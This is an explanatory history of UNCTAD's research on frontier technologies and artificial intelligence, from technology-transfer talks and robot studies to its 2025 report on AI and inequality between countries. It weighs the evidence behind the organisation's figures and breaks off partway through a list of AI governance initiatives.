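# History of UNCTAD's work on frontier technologies and artificial intelligence

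## What UNCTAD is and how it came to study frontier technologies, up to 2018

The United Nations Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD), which has called itself UN Trade and Development since April 2024, is the Geneva-based UN body that works on trade and development for poorer countries. It studies which countries gain economically from artificial intelligence (AI), which fall behind, and what their governments can do about it. It does not build or regulate AI. Its interest in AI grew slowly out of several decades of work on technology, which for most of that time dealt with technologies such as patented industrial processes, renewable energy and factory robots.

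In the early 1960s, developing countries pressed for a conference of their own because they felt that the existing trade and financial institutions served them badly. The conference met in Geneva from March to June 1964, and later that year the UN General Assembly made it a permanent body, according to UNCTAD's own short history (UNCTAD, 2006). Its first Secretary-General, the Argentine economist Raúl Prebisch, argued that the prices of raw materials fall over time relative to those of manufactured goods, so industrial countries collect most of the gains from trade. UNCTAD has since dropped much of Prebisch's vocabulary, but its economists returned to the question of who collects the gains when they began studying robots.

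### Structure and kinds of output

UNCTAD has 195 member states and more than 700 staff. Its regular budget for 2023 was about $79 million. The member states set its programme of work at a ministerial conference held roughly every four years. Between conferences, the Trade and Development Board, on which they also sit, oversees the permanent staff, or secretariat.

UNCTAD's *Guide for Delegates 2019* (2019) divides the organization's work into reflection, dialogue and action. Reflection means research and data. Dialogue means meetings at which governments try to reach agreement. Action means technical assistance, such as the customs software that UNCTAD had installed in over 80 countries by 2006. Some governments dislike calling the dialogue "negotiation", a word they reserve for making legally binding agreements. UNCTAD noted in 2006 that the word had recently disappeared from the organization's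 documents.

UNCTAD's research and dialogue both produce documents under its name, and the two kinds are easily confused. Staff write the flagship reports, and governments do not vote on them. A team under Shamika N. Sirimanne, then director of the technology and logistics division, wrote UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2018* (2018). Colleagues commented on it at an internal meeting, and Mukhisa Kituyi, then Secretary-General, signed the foreword. Papers by single economists are less official than these reports. *Robots and industrialization* (Mayer, 2024) has a notice at the front that the opinions are "solely those of the author" and not necessarily those of UNCTAD or its member states.

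UNCTAD's member states have adopted agreed texts by consensus since the early 1990s, although the formal rules give each state one vote and require a two-thirds majority for substantive decisions of the conference. Any delegation in the room can therefore object to a sentence, which often makes the wording vaguer. A staff report can be much blunter, and it does not commit any government to anything.

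UNCTAD's staff do not claim to be neutral. Rich countries have long complained that the secretariat sides with poor ones. Prebisch replied that it could no more be neutral on development than the World Health Organization could be neutral on malaria, and UNCTAD quotes this reply in its history. The reports do not seem neutral on development either, which is a reason to check where their numbers come from.

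### Technology transfer, the Commission and the first reports

UNCTAD's most ambitious early project on technology was a failed attempt to set rules for licensing. Firms in developing countries licensed much of their technology from foreign companies, often on restrictive terms. In the 1970s, after work in an UNCTAD committee (traced in STEPS Centre's *UNCTAD Committee on Transfer of Technology*), the General Assembly launched negotiations on an international code of conduct for these deals. The draft's central chapter, its fourth, listed 14 practices that a supplier might impose on a buyer, such as forbidding it to export, making it hand over any improvements, or continuing to charge it after the patent had expired.

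Raghavan's news report from Geneva, *United Nations* (1985), described how talks on an international code of conduct for technology transfer collapsed. Delegates worked through a Friday and until four on Saturday morning without agreeing on how key provisions should apply to transnational corporations. UNCTAD's *Draft international code of conduct on the transfer of technology* (1985) records the text as it stood on 5 June 1985.

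The code of conduct stayed a draft. Ten years later, the Secretary-General explained the deadlock in UNCTAD's *Negotiations on an International Code of Conduct on the Transfer of Technology* (1995). The negotiating groups had disagreed about how to judge whether a restriction was abusive. A "competition test" asks whether it harms competition in the market concerned, while a "development test" asks whether it harms the development of the country receiving the technology. By then, the 1994 agreement on intellectual property from the world trade talks, which were held outside UNCTAD, had adopted the competition test. The Secretary-General advised governments to suspend the negotiations formally.

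As that project was coming to an end, UNCTAD took on another role. In 1992 the UN set up the Commission on Science and Technology for Development, which has 43 member states. It reports to the Economic and Social Council and advises both the Council and the General Assembly. The Commission replaced an older set of committees, the "Vienna institutions", which the General Assembly abolished, according to STEPS Centre's *UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development*, after disappointment with the programme they were meant to carry out. According to UNCTAD's *Mandate and Institutional Background*, the Commission first met in New York in April 1993, and UNCTAD's secretariat has done its substantive work since July of that year. The Commission meets for a week each year, and since 2006 it has also followed up the UN's World Summit on the Information Society. UNCTAD's staff prepare the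 Commission's papers, but the Commission is not part of UNCTAD, and its conclusions are those of its member states.

The staff also built up two series of reports. One began as the *E-Commerce and Development Report* and became the *Information Economy Report*. It kept that name until 2017, according to the Geneva Internet Platform's *UNCTAD* page, and then became the *Digital Economy Report*. The 2015 *Information Economy Report* covered e-commerce in developing countries, and the 2017 edition covered digitalization and trade.

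The other is the *Technology and Innovation Report*, which UNCTAD launched in May 2010 to address science and technology issues that mattered to developing countries. *Technology and innovation report 2010* (Bartel, Lim and Gehl Sampath, 2010) was about food security in Africa, and *Technology and Innovation Report 2011* (UNCTAD, 2011) was about renewable energy. UNCTAD lists two more editions before 2018, one on technological collaboration among developing countries in 2012 and one on innovation policy for industry in 2015. None of these four titles refers to AI or digital technology.

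### Robots and industrialization, 2016–2017

UNCTAD's work on automation began in a different division, the one that studies the world economy. In November 2016 the press office announced a policy brief under the headline *Robots threaten up to two thirds of developing country jobs* (2016). The figure came from the World Bank, which had estimated that about two thirds of all jobs in developing countries were in occupations that could experience significant automation. The brief was more cautious than the headline. It said that companies were bringing factories home from low-wage countries ("reshoring") only slowly and in a few sectors, and that much of the debate remained speculative. It advised developing countries to tax robots and to use social transfers to counter the inequality that the loss of low-skilled jobs would cause.

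A year later the same division argued against the kind of estimate that had made the headline. UNCTAD's *Industrial Robots and Inclusive Growth* (2017), a brief drawn from that year's *Trade and Development Report*, points out that studies predicting huge job losses are based on whether a machine could do a task, and mostly leave out whether buying the machine would be profitable for an employer.

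The economists then charted nine manufacturing sectors by how much of their work was routine, a proxy for the technical feasibility of replacing workers with robots, and by how much their workers earned, a proxy for the profit in replacing them. The size of each sector's bubble showed how many robots it had in 2015. Robots were concentrated in better-paid sectors such as cars and electronics. Technical feasibility alone could not explain this pattern, because food processing and clothing had the most routine work, yet clothing, textiles and leather had the lowest use of robots in all of manufacturing. The economists concluded that poor countries could still industrialize in the usual way, by starting with labour-intensive goods.

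The chart supports the claim that wages matter, but nine data points from one year cannot show how long the protection will last as robots get cheaper. Mayer also argues that wages matter, and accepts that the window "will eventually close" as robots spread to lower-wage sectors and then to lower-income countries.

The brief was also less reassuring about the later stages of development. If robots dominate the better-paid industries, a country that starts with clothing may be unable to move up to electronics. Almost half of the world's working robots were in Germany, Japan and the United States, and China had quadrupled its stock since 2010. UNCTAD expected most of the returns to go to the countries and firms that make robots or own the patents in them, though it admitted it had little evidence for this. Prebisch had made a similar complaint about manufactured goods. According to UNCTAD's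 *Robots are coming* (2017), the division's director, Richard Kozul-Wright, said at the launch of the full report that timing was partly to blame, because robots were arriving in a sluggish world economy with too little investment to create new sectors for the workers they displaced. Neither the 2016 press release nor the 2017 brief mentions AI by name.

### The Technology and Innovation Report 2018

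UNCTAD brought these strands together in its May 2018 report, *Harnessing Frontier Technologies for Sustainable Development*. The report focused on the Sustainable Development Goals, 17 goals that UN members adopted in 2015 and aimed to reach by 2030. UNCTAD put the shortfall in investment for those goals in developing countries at $2.5 trillion a year, and presented new technology as a way for governments to achieve more with fewer resources.

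"Frontier technologies" is UNCTAD's name for a changing list of new technologies, including AI, that build on digitalization and connectivity. The Technology and Innovation Report 2018 gave no stricter definition. It sorted the technologies into four clusters (biotechnology, digital, nanotechnology and green), described the list as non-exhaustive, and matched each cluster to particular Sustainable Development Goals in a table taken mostly from an earlier UN report. The category is loose, since the green cluster includes modern cooking stoves, which depend little on digitalization or connectivity. The next edition, in 2021, used a list of eleven technologies instead.

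Why should change be speeding up? UNCTAD gave six reasons:

- New technologies build on earlier ones, so the more there are, the faster others follow.
- Under "Moore's Law" the power of microchips had doubled about every two years for half a century.
- Separate technologies converge. Precision farming, for example, joins sensors, genomics and cloud computing.
- Costs fall. A gigabyte of hard-drive storage cost more than $400,000 in 1980 and two cents in 2016.
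- The Internet and satellite positioning act as platforms on which others build further platforms.
- Starting a business costs less, since a new firm can rent computing power instead of buying servers.

The reasons overlap, since the second explains much of the fourth and the sixth. The team conceded that nobody knew how long Moore's Law would hold. The chapter's confidence comes partly from its sources. Several of its forecasts rely on the writings of one of its outside contributors, who came from Singularity University, a Californian institute devoted to exponential technology.

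AI has a small place in the chapter, which covers the technologies under seven headings. AI shares the first with big data and the Internet of Things, meaning everyday objects and machines that send data over the Internet. In a short passage on AI, UNCTAD wrote that after years of stagnation, machine learning had made great advances thanks to large data sets, cheap cloud computing and better processors, and had proved more accurate than doctors at diagnosing some cancers. The four subheadings on applications, which cover health care, agriculture, water management and development statistics, all name big data or the Internet of Things but not AI. The examples focus on data and sensors too. Health officials in Uganda mapped a typhoid outbreak, sensors in Bangladesh helped scientists to study arsenic in groundwater, and researchers in Rwanda found that purchases of phone credit tracked what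 households spent on food. The section ends by advising governments to consider a national big data strategy.

The team briefly raised two worries that later became central to UNCTAD's work on AI. It noted that algorithms that decide on credit applications can make errors and may discriminate. It also feared that firms that merge and pool their data, as seed and farm-machinery companies were starting to do, could gain too much market power.

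UNCTAD gave far more space to jobs. It first explained that this wave of automation might be worse than earlier ones because it was faster, created less work for people with modest skills, and hit every sector at once, leaving displaced workers with no obvious sector to move to. It then countered with the argument from 2017 that what matters for most developing countries is whether automation is profitable. Robots would rarely be profitable in the least developed countries, the UN's official category for the poorest and most economically vulnerable states. Fears about short-term job losses therefore "may be exaggerated".

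The conclusion is weaker than it sounds. In the sentence before it, the team accepted that countries that don't use robots may lose more jobs than countries that do, because they have to compete with them. This gives poor countries more reason for fear. The chapter's closing list of key messages also includes a warning that rapid technological change could destroy more jobs than it creates in the short term.

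A box on China reports that robot sales there reached about 68,000 in 2015, a fifth more than the year before, and that the electronics assembler Foxconn planned to automate entire factories. Development economists had expected simple manufacturing to move to poorer countries as Chinese wages rose, as it had once moved to China, but if China automates instead, the work stays there. UNCTAD wrote in the box that lower-income countries "are seeing export-led manufacturing fading away" as a possible strategy.

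Low wages can protect the jobs that a poor country already has, but they do not bring in factories that stay in China. The reassuring overview and the less reassuring box can both be right if they apply to different industries. Foxconn assembles electronics, where the 2017 chart showed that using robots was already profitable, while clothing had not reached that point. But the team did not draw that distinction, and the box relies largely on press reports of one company's plans.

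The report has stronger evidence for the gap in capabilities. In 2014 the world had 1,098 full-time-equivalent researchers per million people. Sub-Saharan Africa had 87.9 and the least developed countries 63.4, about a seventeenth of the world figure. The count covers researchers in every field, so it doesn't measure AI capacity in particular, and it doesn't measure what researchers produce. UNCTAD argued that a country with so few researchers has trouble judging technologies from abroad as well as inventing its own. Its example was synthetic biology, where a state without its own research capacity will struggle to write and enforce the safety rules that a competitive industry needs.

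## 2019 to 2023: AI as one technology among many

Between 2019 and 2023, two teams in UNCTAD's technology and logistics division wrote regularly about AI, but neither devoted a report to it. The *Digital Economy Report* examined who makes money from data, and covered AI because it runs on data. The *Technology and Innovation Report* grouped AI with other technologies, such as drones and solar panels, and assessed which countries were ready for the whole group.

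### How data concentrate a market

The *Digital Economy Report* of 2019 examined who creates and who captures value from data. The 2018 report had mentioned in passing that firms might gain too much market power by pooling their data, and the 2019 report discussed this at length. According to UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2021* (2021), the 2019 report analysed how a few global platforms had concentrated digital markets and what that meant for competition and consumer protection policy. The next edition, *Digital Economy Report 2021* (2021), extended the argument to data that cross borders.

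A platform is an online service that brings groups of users together, as Amazon does with buyers and sellers. It grows through network effects, meaning each new user makes the service more useful to the others. Because buyers and sellers attract each other, a rival with a better website but few users has little to offer either group.

The platform also records what its users do. One person's clicks are worth nothing alone, but a company that combines the clicks of millions can find patterns in them and sell the result, for instance as targeted advertising. With more data, a company can also train better AI algorithms, which improve the service and attract more users, who generate more data.

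Economists call data non-rival because any number of companies can use the same data without using them up. But a platform can keep its data from others by technical or legal means, and UNCTAD argued that this gives the platform something close to a monopoly.

The leading platforms spent part of their profits on widening the gap. Between January 2016 and January 2021, there were 308 takeovers of AI start-ups, worth $28.4 billion. The five most frequent buyers were all large American technology companies, led by Apple. The platforms also invested in submarine cables and data centres. By the end of 2020, Amazon and Microsoft earned 52 per cent of global revenue from cloud infrastructure, the computing power that other firms rent.

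It is less clear how long such positions last. UNCTAD expected the concentration to continue because newcomers struggle against existing network effects. Yet a table in the same report lists the largest computer companies by revenue, and only HP is in the top five in both 1995 and 2020. UNCTAD used the table to show that innovation can unseat leading firms, but did not explain why network effects would stop that from happening again.

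### The United States and China

The figures that UNCTAD gave for the two leading countries in 2021 are striking. The United States and China together had:

- 94 per cent of the funding of AI start-ups from 2016 to 2020
- 70 per cent of the world's top AI researchers
- about half of the "hyperscale" data centres, the very large ones that cloud companies use
- almost 90 per cent of the market value of the largest digital platforms

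The funding figure of 94 per cent is too precise, because it comes from CB Insights, a commercial database, and investors do not disclose the value of every deal. A separate estimate for 2019, which UNCTAD cites, put disclosed investment in private AI companies at nearly $40 billion and the true total at as much as $74 billion. Even if 94 per cent of the disclosed money went to the two countries and all the undisclosed money went elsewhere, which is very unlikely, they would still have received about half of the higher total, so their lead is real.

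The figure for researchers needs more care because it is based on where they work. By that measure, the United States had 59 per cent and China 11 per cent. By country of origin, China had 29 per cent and the United States 20 per cent, so about half of these researchers came from other countries, notably India and Iran. Of the foreign students who earned AI doctorates in the United States between 2014 and 2018 and then took jobs, almost 90 per cent stayed in the country. Poorer countries that train more AI specialists may therefore lose them to the United States.

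China trailed in semiconductors, with 5 per cent of world sales in 2020, compared with 47 per cent for the United States and 20 per cent for South Korea.

### The case for governing data globally

UNCTAD feared that developing countries would become "mere providers of raw data" and then have to pay for the products that foreign companies made from those data. Prebisch had made a similar complaint about countries that exported raw materials and imported manufactured goods. The parallel is imperfect because a country that exports data can keep a copy, unlike one that exports copper. According to UNCTAD, poor countries mainly lack the capacity to process their data.

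UNCTAD did not recommend keeping data within national borders as a general rule, because it saw no obvious link between where a country stores its data and whether it profits from them. It also rejected completely free flows of data across borders, since governments have legitimate reasons to protect privacy and security.

In UNCTAD's account, which it admitted was somewhat simplified, the American approach to regulating data left control to companies, the Chinese approach gave it to the government, and the European Union's gave it to individuals. UNCTAD thought these differences could split the Internet into separate zones, which would raise costs for small firms and leave poorer countries following rules that others had made.

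Trade agreements already included some rules on cross-border data, but UNCTAD considered them the wrong place for such rules because much of this data is not part of any sale, nobody keeps official statistics on it, and trade negotiators tend to meet in private. UNCTAD wanted a global framework that would settle definitions, terms of access and common standards, and treat some data as a public good. The framework would most likely need a new international body, ideally under the United Nations. UNCTAD conceded that proposing a new body in an age of populism "may seem self-defeating", but argued that the same conditions made it more necessary.

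As a UN organization, UNCTAD has an interest in recommending a UN solution. The independent studies it reviewed are better evidence, but they disagree about how much the European Union's data protection law would disrupt business. Before the law took effect, Bauer and colleagues (2013) used a simulation to predict that limits on data flows would shrink the EU's economy by 0.8 to 3.9 per cent. Tomiura and colleagues (2019) later surveyed larger Japanese firms and found much less disruption. About 5 per cent said the law had hurt them, and only 1 per cent had transformed or ended their business with the EU.

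Spiezia and Tscheke (2020) found that trade in goods between countries rose by 6 to 8 per cent when they signed the same privacy agreement. This supports UNCTAD's claim that common rules help. It does not show that the rules must be global or need a new institution, because the agreements studied were the Council of Europe's data protection convention and US agreements with the EU and Switzerland. Governments eventually agreed to a working group in 2024.

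### Eleven technologies and a market forecast

The *Technology and Innovation Report 2021* appeared in February of that year, seven months before the report on data flows. It replaced the loose clusters of 2018 with a list of eleven technologies and collected an estimate and a forecast of annual sales for each.

| Technology | Estimate, $ billion (year) | Forecast, $ billion (year) |
|---|---|---|
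| Internet of Things | 130 (2018) | 1,500 (2025) |
| Drones | 69 (2017) | 141 (2023) |
| Solar photovoltaic | 54 (2018) | 334 (2026) |
| Big data | 32 (2017) | 157 (2026) |
| Robotics | 32 (2018) | 499 (2025) |
| AI | 16 (2017) | 191 (2024) |
| 3D printing | 10 (2018) | 44 (2025) |
| Gene editing | 3.7 (2018) | 9.7 (2025) |
| Nanotechnology | 1 (2018) | 2.2 (2025) |
| Blockchain | 0.7 (2017) | 61 (2024) |
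| 5G | 0.6 (2018) | 277 (2025) |

UNCTAD put the combined market for these technologies at $350 billion in 2018 and projected that it would reach $3.2 trillion in 2025. AI accounted for about 5 per cent of the 2018 total and 6 per cent of the 2025 total, compared with about 37 and 46 per cent for the Internet of Things. On these figures, AI was a mid-sized industry and would remain one, worth less in the mid-2020s than 5G or solar panels.

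The forecast is weak evidence of anything except market sentiment. Its figures came from commercial market-research firms and press coverage of their reports. UNCTAD took its 2017 and 2024 figures for AI from different sources, so part of the apparent growth may come from different definitions of AI. The totals also combine figures from different years, as the table shows. UNCTAD warned that some estimates might be "over-hyped" and that there might be considerable double counting, because the Internet of Things relies on AI and big data.

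According to a technical annex, the research firms' figures disagreed, so UNCTAD's staff chose those that gave the largest annual growth rate. The $3.2 trillion is therefore close to the most optimistic total they could have assembled, not a central estimate. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, repeated both totals in his foreword without any of these warnings.

AI was already far ahead when measured by research instead of sales. UNCTAD counted 403,596 scientific publications on AI between 1996 and 2018, about 40 per cent of the total for all eleven technologies, and 116,600 patents, about 44 per cent. These counts are rough too, because the staff searched for "AI" and "artificial intelligence" but not for "machine learning" or "neural network", and would have counted a paper on AI and robotics twice. Still, in 2021 the publications were a better clue than the sales to which of the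 eleven might matter most.

### The readiness index

UNCTAD also built a ranking of 158 countries by their capacity to use, adopt and adapt frontier technologies. A person who talks to a chatbot uses the technology, a company that runs one on its website adopts it, and a company that changes it to suit local customers adapts it. The readiness index combines nine indicators in five blocks:

- **Digital infrastructure:** the share of people who use the Internet, and the average download speed.
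- **Skills:** expected years of schooling, and the share of workers in high-skill jobs.
- **Research:** the number of publications and the number of patents on the eleven technologies.
- **Industry:** high-technology goods as a share of goods exports, and services that can be delivered online as a share of services exports.
- **Finance:** bank and other domestic credit to the private sector, as a share of GDP.

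Clovis Freire, who led the team, explained the choice of blocks in *The impact of frontier technologies on inequalities across countries*, an article for the UN's industrial development organization. He wrote that infrastructure, skills and research follow a scheme by the economist Sanjaya Lall. Industry is included because what a country already makes affects what it can learn to make next, and finance because innovators need credit.

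The statistical appendix sets out the calculation. When a country had no recent figure, the staff used its latest available one, and they dropped countries that still had gaps or had extreme values. They took logarithms of the most skewed indicators, such as patents, so that a few countries with very high values would not dominate the results. They then put all nine indicators on a common scale by subtracting the average μ from each value X and dividing by the standard deviation σ, giving z = (X − μ)/σ. Finally, they rescaled the result as (z − min)/(max − min), so that the lowest country scores 0 and the highest scores 1.

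The staff combined the nine indicators using principal component analysis, which replaces overlapping indicators with a few weighted sums ("components") that preserve as much of the variation between countries as possible. A plain average would have counted some advantages several times, because countries with many Internet users also tend to have long schooling. Three components preserved more than 80 per cent of the variation. One consists mainly of Internet use, schooling and skilled jobs, another mainly of publications, patents and high-technology exports, and the third almost entirely of digital services exports. The final score is a weighted combination of the three, again rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

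The United States ranked first with a score of 1.00, followed by Switzerland and the United Kingdom. China ranked 25th overall, first in research and 99th in digital infrastructure. The average score was 0.44 for all countries and 0.12 for the least developed countries.

UNCTAD then compared each country's rank with the rank that its income per person would predict. India did best, ranking 43rd, 65 places higher than its income predicted (108th). The Philippines ranked 57 places higher than predicted. UNCTAD attributed India's result to its large supply of skilled but inexpensive workers and its big home market, which attracts multinational companies.

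India's size probably also helped its score. UNCTAD counted total papers and patents, not the number per person, which gave a country of more than a billion people an advantage in the research block. India ranked 4th there, but 93rd in infrastructure and 108th in skills. Because the score partly depends on size, comparing it with income per person favors large, poor countries.

The index has other limits, some of which UNCTAD acknowledged. Official data miss informal firms, and years of schooling are a poor measure of skills in a country whose graduates emigrate. The scores are relative, so a country can improve and still fall in the ranking, and the United States' score of 1.00 does not mean that it was fully prepared. The weights reflect how the indicators vary between countries, not how much each one helps a firm to adopt AI. UNCTAD described the index as a measure of the capacity to use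 technology "equitably", but none of the nine indicators measures inequality within a country. The index therefore does not capture gaps such as the one in China in 2018, when 75 per cent of people in cities had Internet coverage, compared with 38 per cent in the countryside.

UNCTAD tested whether countries with higher index scores also used the technologies more. It compared the scores with solar power capacity and with imports of industrial robots and nanomaterials, and the index accounted for between 43 and 54 per cent of the variation in each. UNCTAD could not run the same test for AI, because AI is built into too many other products to be identified in trade statistics.

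### Three scenarios for AI

The 2021 report gave AI special treatment, although AI made up only a modest share of its forecast. A nine-page annex listed AI ethics guidelines, and AI was the only technology for which UNCTAD sketched scenarios of inequality between countries. The scenarios differ in what AI learns from.

If AI is trained mainly on data about people, such as what they search for, buy and watch, the gains would go to the United States and China, whose platforms collect those data from users all over the world. Other rich countries would fall behind along with the poor ones. UNCTAD quoted an estimate that AI would add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030, with $7 trillion of it going to China and $3.7 trillion to North America.

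If AI learns mainly from the Internet of Things, the useful data come from machines. Manufacturers would use performance data from connected equipment to build better machines and goods. This would favor places with strong manufacturing, such as the European Union, Japan and South Korea, which could keep up with the two leaders. UNCTAD saw this as a continuation of the divide that industrialization had opened in the nineteenth century.

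The remaining possibility was that AI would need less data. Researchers were reviving the idea of giving machines a conceptual picture of the world so that they could generalize from a few examples, as people do. Huge collections of user data would then lose much of their value, and the United States and China would have no particular advantage. But developing such AI would still take money and expertise, which are easier to find in developed countries.

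UNCTAD called the scenarios "probable" without saying how likely each was. It also did not connect them to its own forecast that the Internet of Things would make up nearly half of the market, which would seem to favour the manufacturing countries. Most developing countries lose ground in all three scenarios, so it matters less to them which one occurs. UNCTAD advised them to adopt the new technologies while still diversifying into industries that use older ones.

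The breakthrough came in November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. It did not fit any of the scenarios well. ChatGPT ran on a model trained largely on text from websites and books, not on records of what platform users or machines do.

### The green report of 2023

The next *Technology and Innovation Report*, *Opening Green Windows*, came out in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT. It was about how developing countries could benefit from the shift to low-carbon technology. UNCTAD expanded its list from 11 technologies to 17, and all six additions were green technologies, including wind power, green hydrogen and electric vehicles. AI remained on the list but was not the report's theme.

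The timing probably explains this better than any judgement about AI does. UNCTAD consulted outside experts on the 2021 report 14 months before publishing it. On a similar schedule, it would have chosen the subject of the 2023 report well before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The member states on the Commission on Science and Technology for Development were also slow to single out AI. Digital Watch's *Commission on Science and Technology for Development* lists the Commission's priority themes, which included blockchain in 2021 and "Industry 4.0", a label for AI, robotics and connected machines in manufacturing, in 2022. The 2023 themes were water and sanitation, and cleaner and more competitive production, while AI was the subject of a side event.

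## 2024 to April 2025: a new name and a report devoted to AI

UNCTAD published its first report devoted to AI in April 2025, almost two and a half years after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the meantime it took a new name and published a report on how digital technology harms the environment.

### The new name

On 9 April 2024, at the start of its sixtieth anniversary celebrations, UNCTAD announced that it would present itself as UN Trade and Development, with a single new logo. Its Secretary-General, Rebeca Grynspan, explained that few people recognized the old name or knew what it stood for, and that an audit had found 31 logos and 29 websites in use (UN Geneva, *Press Conference*, 2024). Raja (2024), in *UNCTAD re-brands itself as UN Trade and Development*, quotes her as wanting "our mission to be better understood".

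Little else changed. When a reporter asked whether UNCTAD would remain the short name, Grynspan said it would and added, "We continue to be a conference." The full old name is still on the title page of the 2025 report on AI.

The stated reasons for the new name did not include AI. The official announcement, UNCTAD (2024), does not mention it, though it does mention the pandemic, geopolitical tensions and climate change. Grynspan mentioned the digital economy in passing, calling it "both an opportunity and a major disruptor". When asked what would be different, she talked mostly about climate change and the ocean economy.

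### The Digital Economy Report 2024

Earlier editions of the Digital Economy Report examined who profits from data. The 2024 edition, *Shaping an Environmentally Sustainable and Inclusive Digital Future*, covered the environmental harm from digitalization. AI adds to that harm because it needs a great deal of computing, and data centres use large amounts of electricity and water. UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025) drew on this earlier work and pointed out that developing countries supply rare-earth metals for the hardware and live with the damage from mining.

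The 2025 report appears to overstate AI's greenhouse gas emissions by a wide margin. In a footnote, UNCTAD repeats an estimate from another UN document that AI emits more than the world's airlines, and adds that data centres use around 1 per cent of the world's electricity. Power generation causes roughly two fifths of energy-related carbon dioxide emissions, so data centres would account for about 0.4 per cent of them, and AI for only part of that. Aviation accounts for about 2.5 per cent.

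### Why AI might not help poorer countries

Two UNCTAD economists, Jackie Si Tou and Antonio Vezzani, prepared the 2025 report, with substantial input from Our Hong Kong Foundation, a think tank. UNCTAD also thanks outside experts for their comments, including an employee of Microsoft, one of the companies whose dominance the report criticizes.

The report's main argument is that AI is "not inherently inclusive", in the words of UNCTAD's press release, *AI's $4.8 trillion future*. New technology makes economies grow, but markets do not spread the gains by themselves. UNCTAD thought that companies generally develop AI to replace workers rather than help them, and that this could weaken the advantage many developing countries get from low labour costs.

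That is a more pessimistic view than UNCTAD took in 2017 and 2018, when its economists argued that low wages protected poor countries because robots would not be profitable there. The earlier argument probably applies better to clothing factories than to call centres, because a company has to buy and install robots at each site but can deploy an existing AI service almost anywhere.

Some of the best evidence also comes from call centres. UNCTAD describes a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2023) of customer-service agents, some of them in the Philippines, whose employer introduced an AI chat assistant in stages. Agents with the assistant resolved 14 per cent more issues per hour. The newest and least skilled agents improved most and kept some of the gain when the software was down, apparently because they had learned from it. This pattern looks inclusive, but it also gives employers a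 reason to hire less skilled people at lower wages, and a better system might replace the agents entirely.

UNCTAD contrasted this result with a 2024 paper by Toner-Rodgers, which reported that AI helped the best materials scientists far more than the weakest. In May 2025, a month after UNCTAD's report came out, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Toner-Rodgers had been a student, said it had no confidence in the paper's data. This weakens the support for UNCTAD's view that AI could widen gaps between workers as easily as narrow them. Most of the other productivity studies cover early adopters in rich countries, and UNCTAD accepted that latecomers might not see the same gains.

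### Market concentration

On concentration, the report adds the cost of computing to the 2021 argument about data. The cost of training the most advanced models had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016, a rate that compounds to more than a thousandfold in eight years. Few organizations can afford that, and UNCTAD expected most smaller firms to adapt existing models instead of building their own.

The press release says that 100 firms account for 40 per cent of the world's corporate spending on research and development. About half of them are headquartered in the United States and 13 per cent in China, and no other developing country has any. But the 40 per cent figure, which is for 2022, covers all kinds of research, including medicines and cars. Software and computer services made up about a quarter of these firms' spending, up from 9 per cent in 2012.

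UNCTAD took its figures on private AI investment from Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024*. In 2023, the United States received $67 billion, or 70 per cent of the world total. China followed with $7.8 billion, and India was tenth with $1.4 billion. Together, the United States and China accounted for about 78 per cent, compared with the 94 per cent of start-up funding that UNCTAD reported for 2016 to 2020. The two percentages measure different things, so they don't show that investment had become less concentrated. The newer one also excludes state money. Elsewhere in its own report, UNCTAD cites an estimate that Chinese state-backed initiatives had put $210 billion into AI-related firms over a decade.

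UNCTAD also used a figure from the wrong market when it wrote that Nvidia had a 90 per cent share of the graphics processors critical for large-scale computation. It cited a count of graphics cards shipped for personal computers, which are mostly different from the chips used in data centres. Nvidia did dominate both markets, but the 90 per cent figure does not measure its share of the market for AI chips.

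### Infrastructure, data and skills

UNCTAD built its advice around three "leverage points": infrastructure, data and skills. Infrastructure covers electricity, Internet access, computing power and storage. Data must be varied and of good quality, or an AI model trained on it learns the wrong patterns. Skills range from basic data literacy to designing algorithms. Each makes the others more useful. More computing power lets a country process more data, and skilled people get more out of both.

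This advice is hard for a poor government to follow because it implies working on everything at once. UNCTAD made it more manageable by separating the capacity to adopt AI from the capacity to develop it. It called countries that are weak at both "laggards" and countries that are strong at both "leaders". "Practitioners" adopt AI but develop little, while "creators" develop AI but adopt little. A country might move from laggard to practitioner before it tries to develop its own AI.

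The measurements behind this scheme are rough. For skills, UNCTAD measured the capacity to adopt by the share of working-age people with higher education, and the capacity to develop by the number of developers registered on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, relative to the working-age population. Singapore scored 27 per cent and Hong Kong 25 per cent, so high that the staff cut off the chart at 10 per cent. It is unlikely that more than a quarter of working-age Singaporeans write software, so the count must include something else, perhaps duplicate accounts or people who live elsewhere.

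The staff also updated the readiness index. China rose from 28th in 2022 to 21st in 2024, and India from 48th to 36th, although both still ranked around 100th for digital infrastructure.

UNCTAD's practical suggestions were modest: designing AI around existing infrastructure, finding new sources of data, keeping the interface simple and looking for partners. Its case studies, which include tools for spotting crop disease and a portable X-ray machine with AI, show that such projects can work. But UNCTAD picked them as good examples, so they don't indicate how often similar projects fail.

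### Jobs, strategies and the 118 countries

The press release gave three figures that news outlets could easily repeat, and each needs some unpacking.

UNCTAD based its statement that AI could affect up to 40 per cent of jobs worldwide on one study by economists at the International Monetary Fund (Cazzaniga et al., 2024). They estimated exposure, meaning how far AI could perform or assist with the tasks in a job, and did not forecast job losses. In advanced economies, 33 per cent of jobs were exposed to automation and another 27 per cent to augmentation, where AI helps the worker. In low-income countries, the shares were 18 and 8 per cent.

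Some of the coverage omitted this distinction. Sherrer (2025) wrote in *AI Boom Risks 40% of Jobs, Deepens Inequality* that AI could affect these jobs "through automation and job displacement". UNCTAD's own economists had criticized estimates of this type in 2017.

Estimates also depend heavily on the method used. Gmyrek and colleagues, who covered only generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code), put the share of jobs exposed to automation at 5.5 per cent in high-income countries and 0.4 per cent in low-income ones. In a later review, the European Training Foundation, an EU agency, described the effects of AI on labour markets as mixed, partly because studies use such different methods (ETF, 2026).

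The claim that less than a third of developing countries have an AI strategy also relies on the Stanford index and describes the end of 2023, when about two thirds of developed countries had one. UNCTAD counted 89 national strategies, 6 of them from the roughly 45 least developed countries. A government can publish a strategy without funding it, but a gap this wide probably reflects a difference in capacity.

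Finally, there are the 118 countries "absent from major AI governance discussions". This number comes from the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, which checked how many countries had taken part in seven initiatives:

- the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, from 2019
- the G20's AI principles, from 2019
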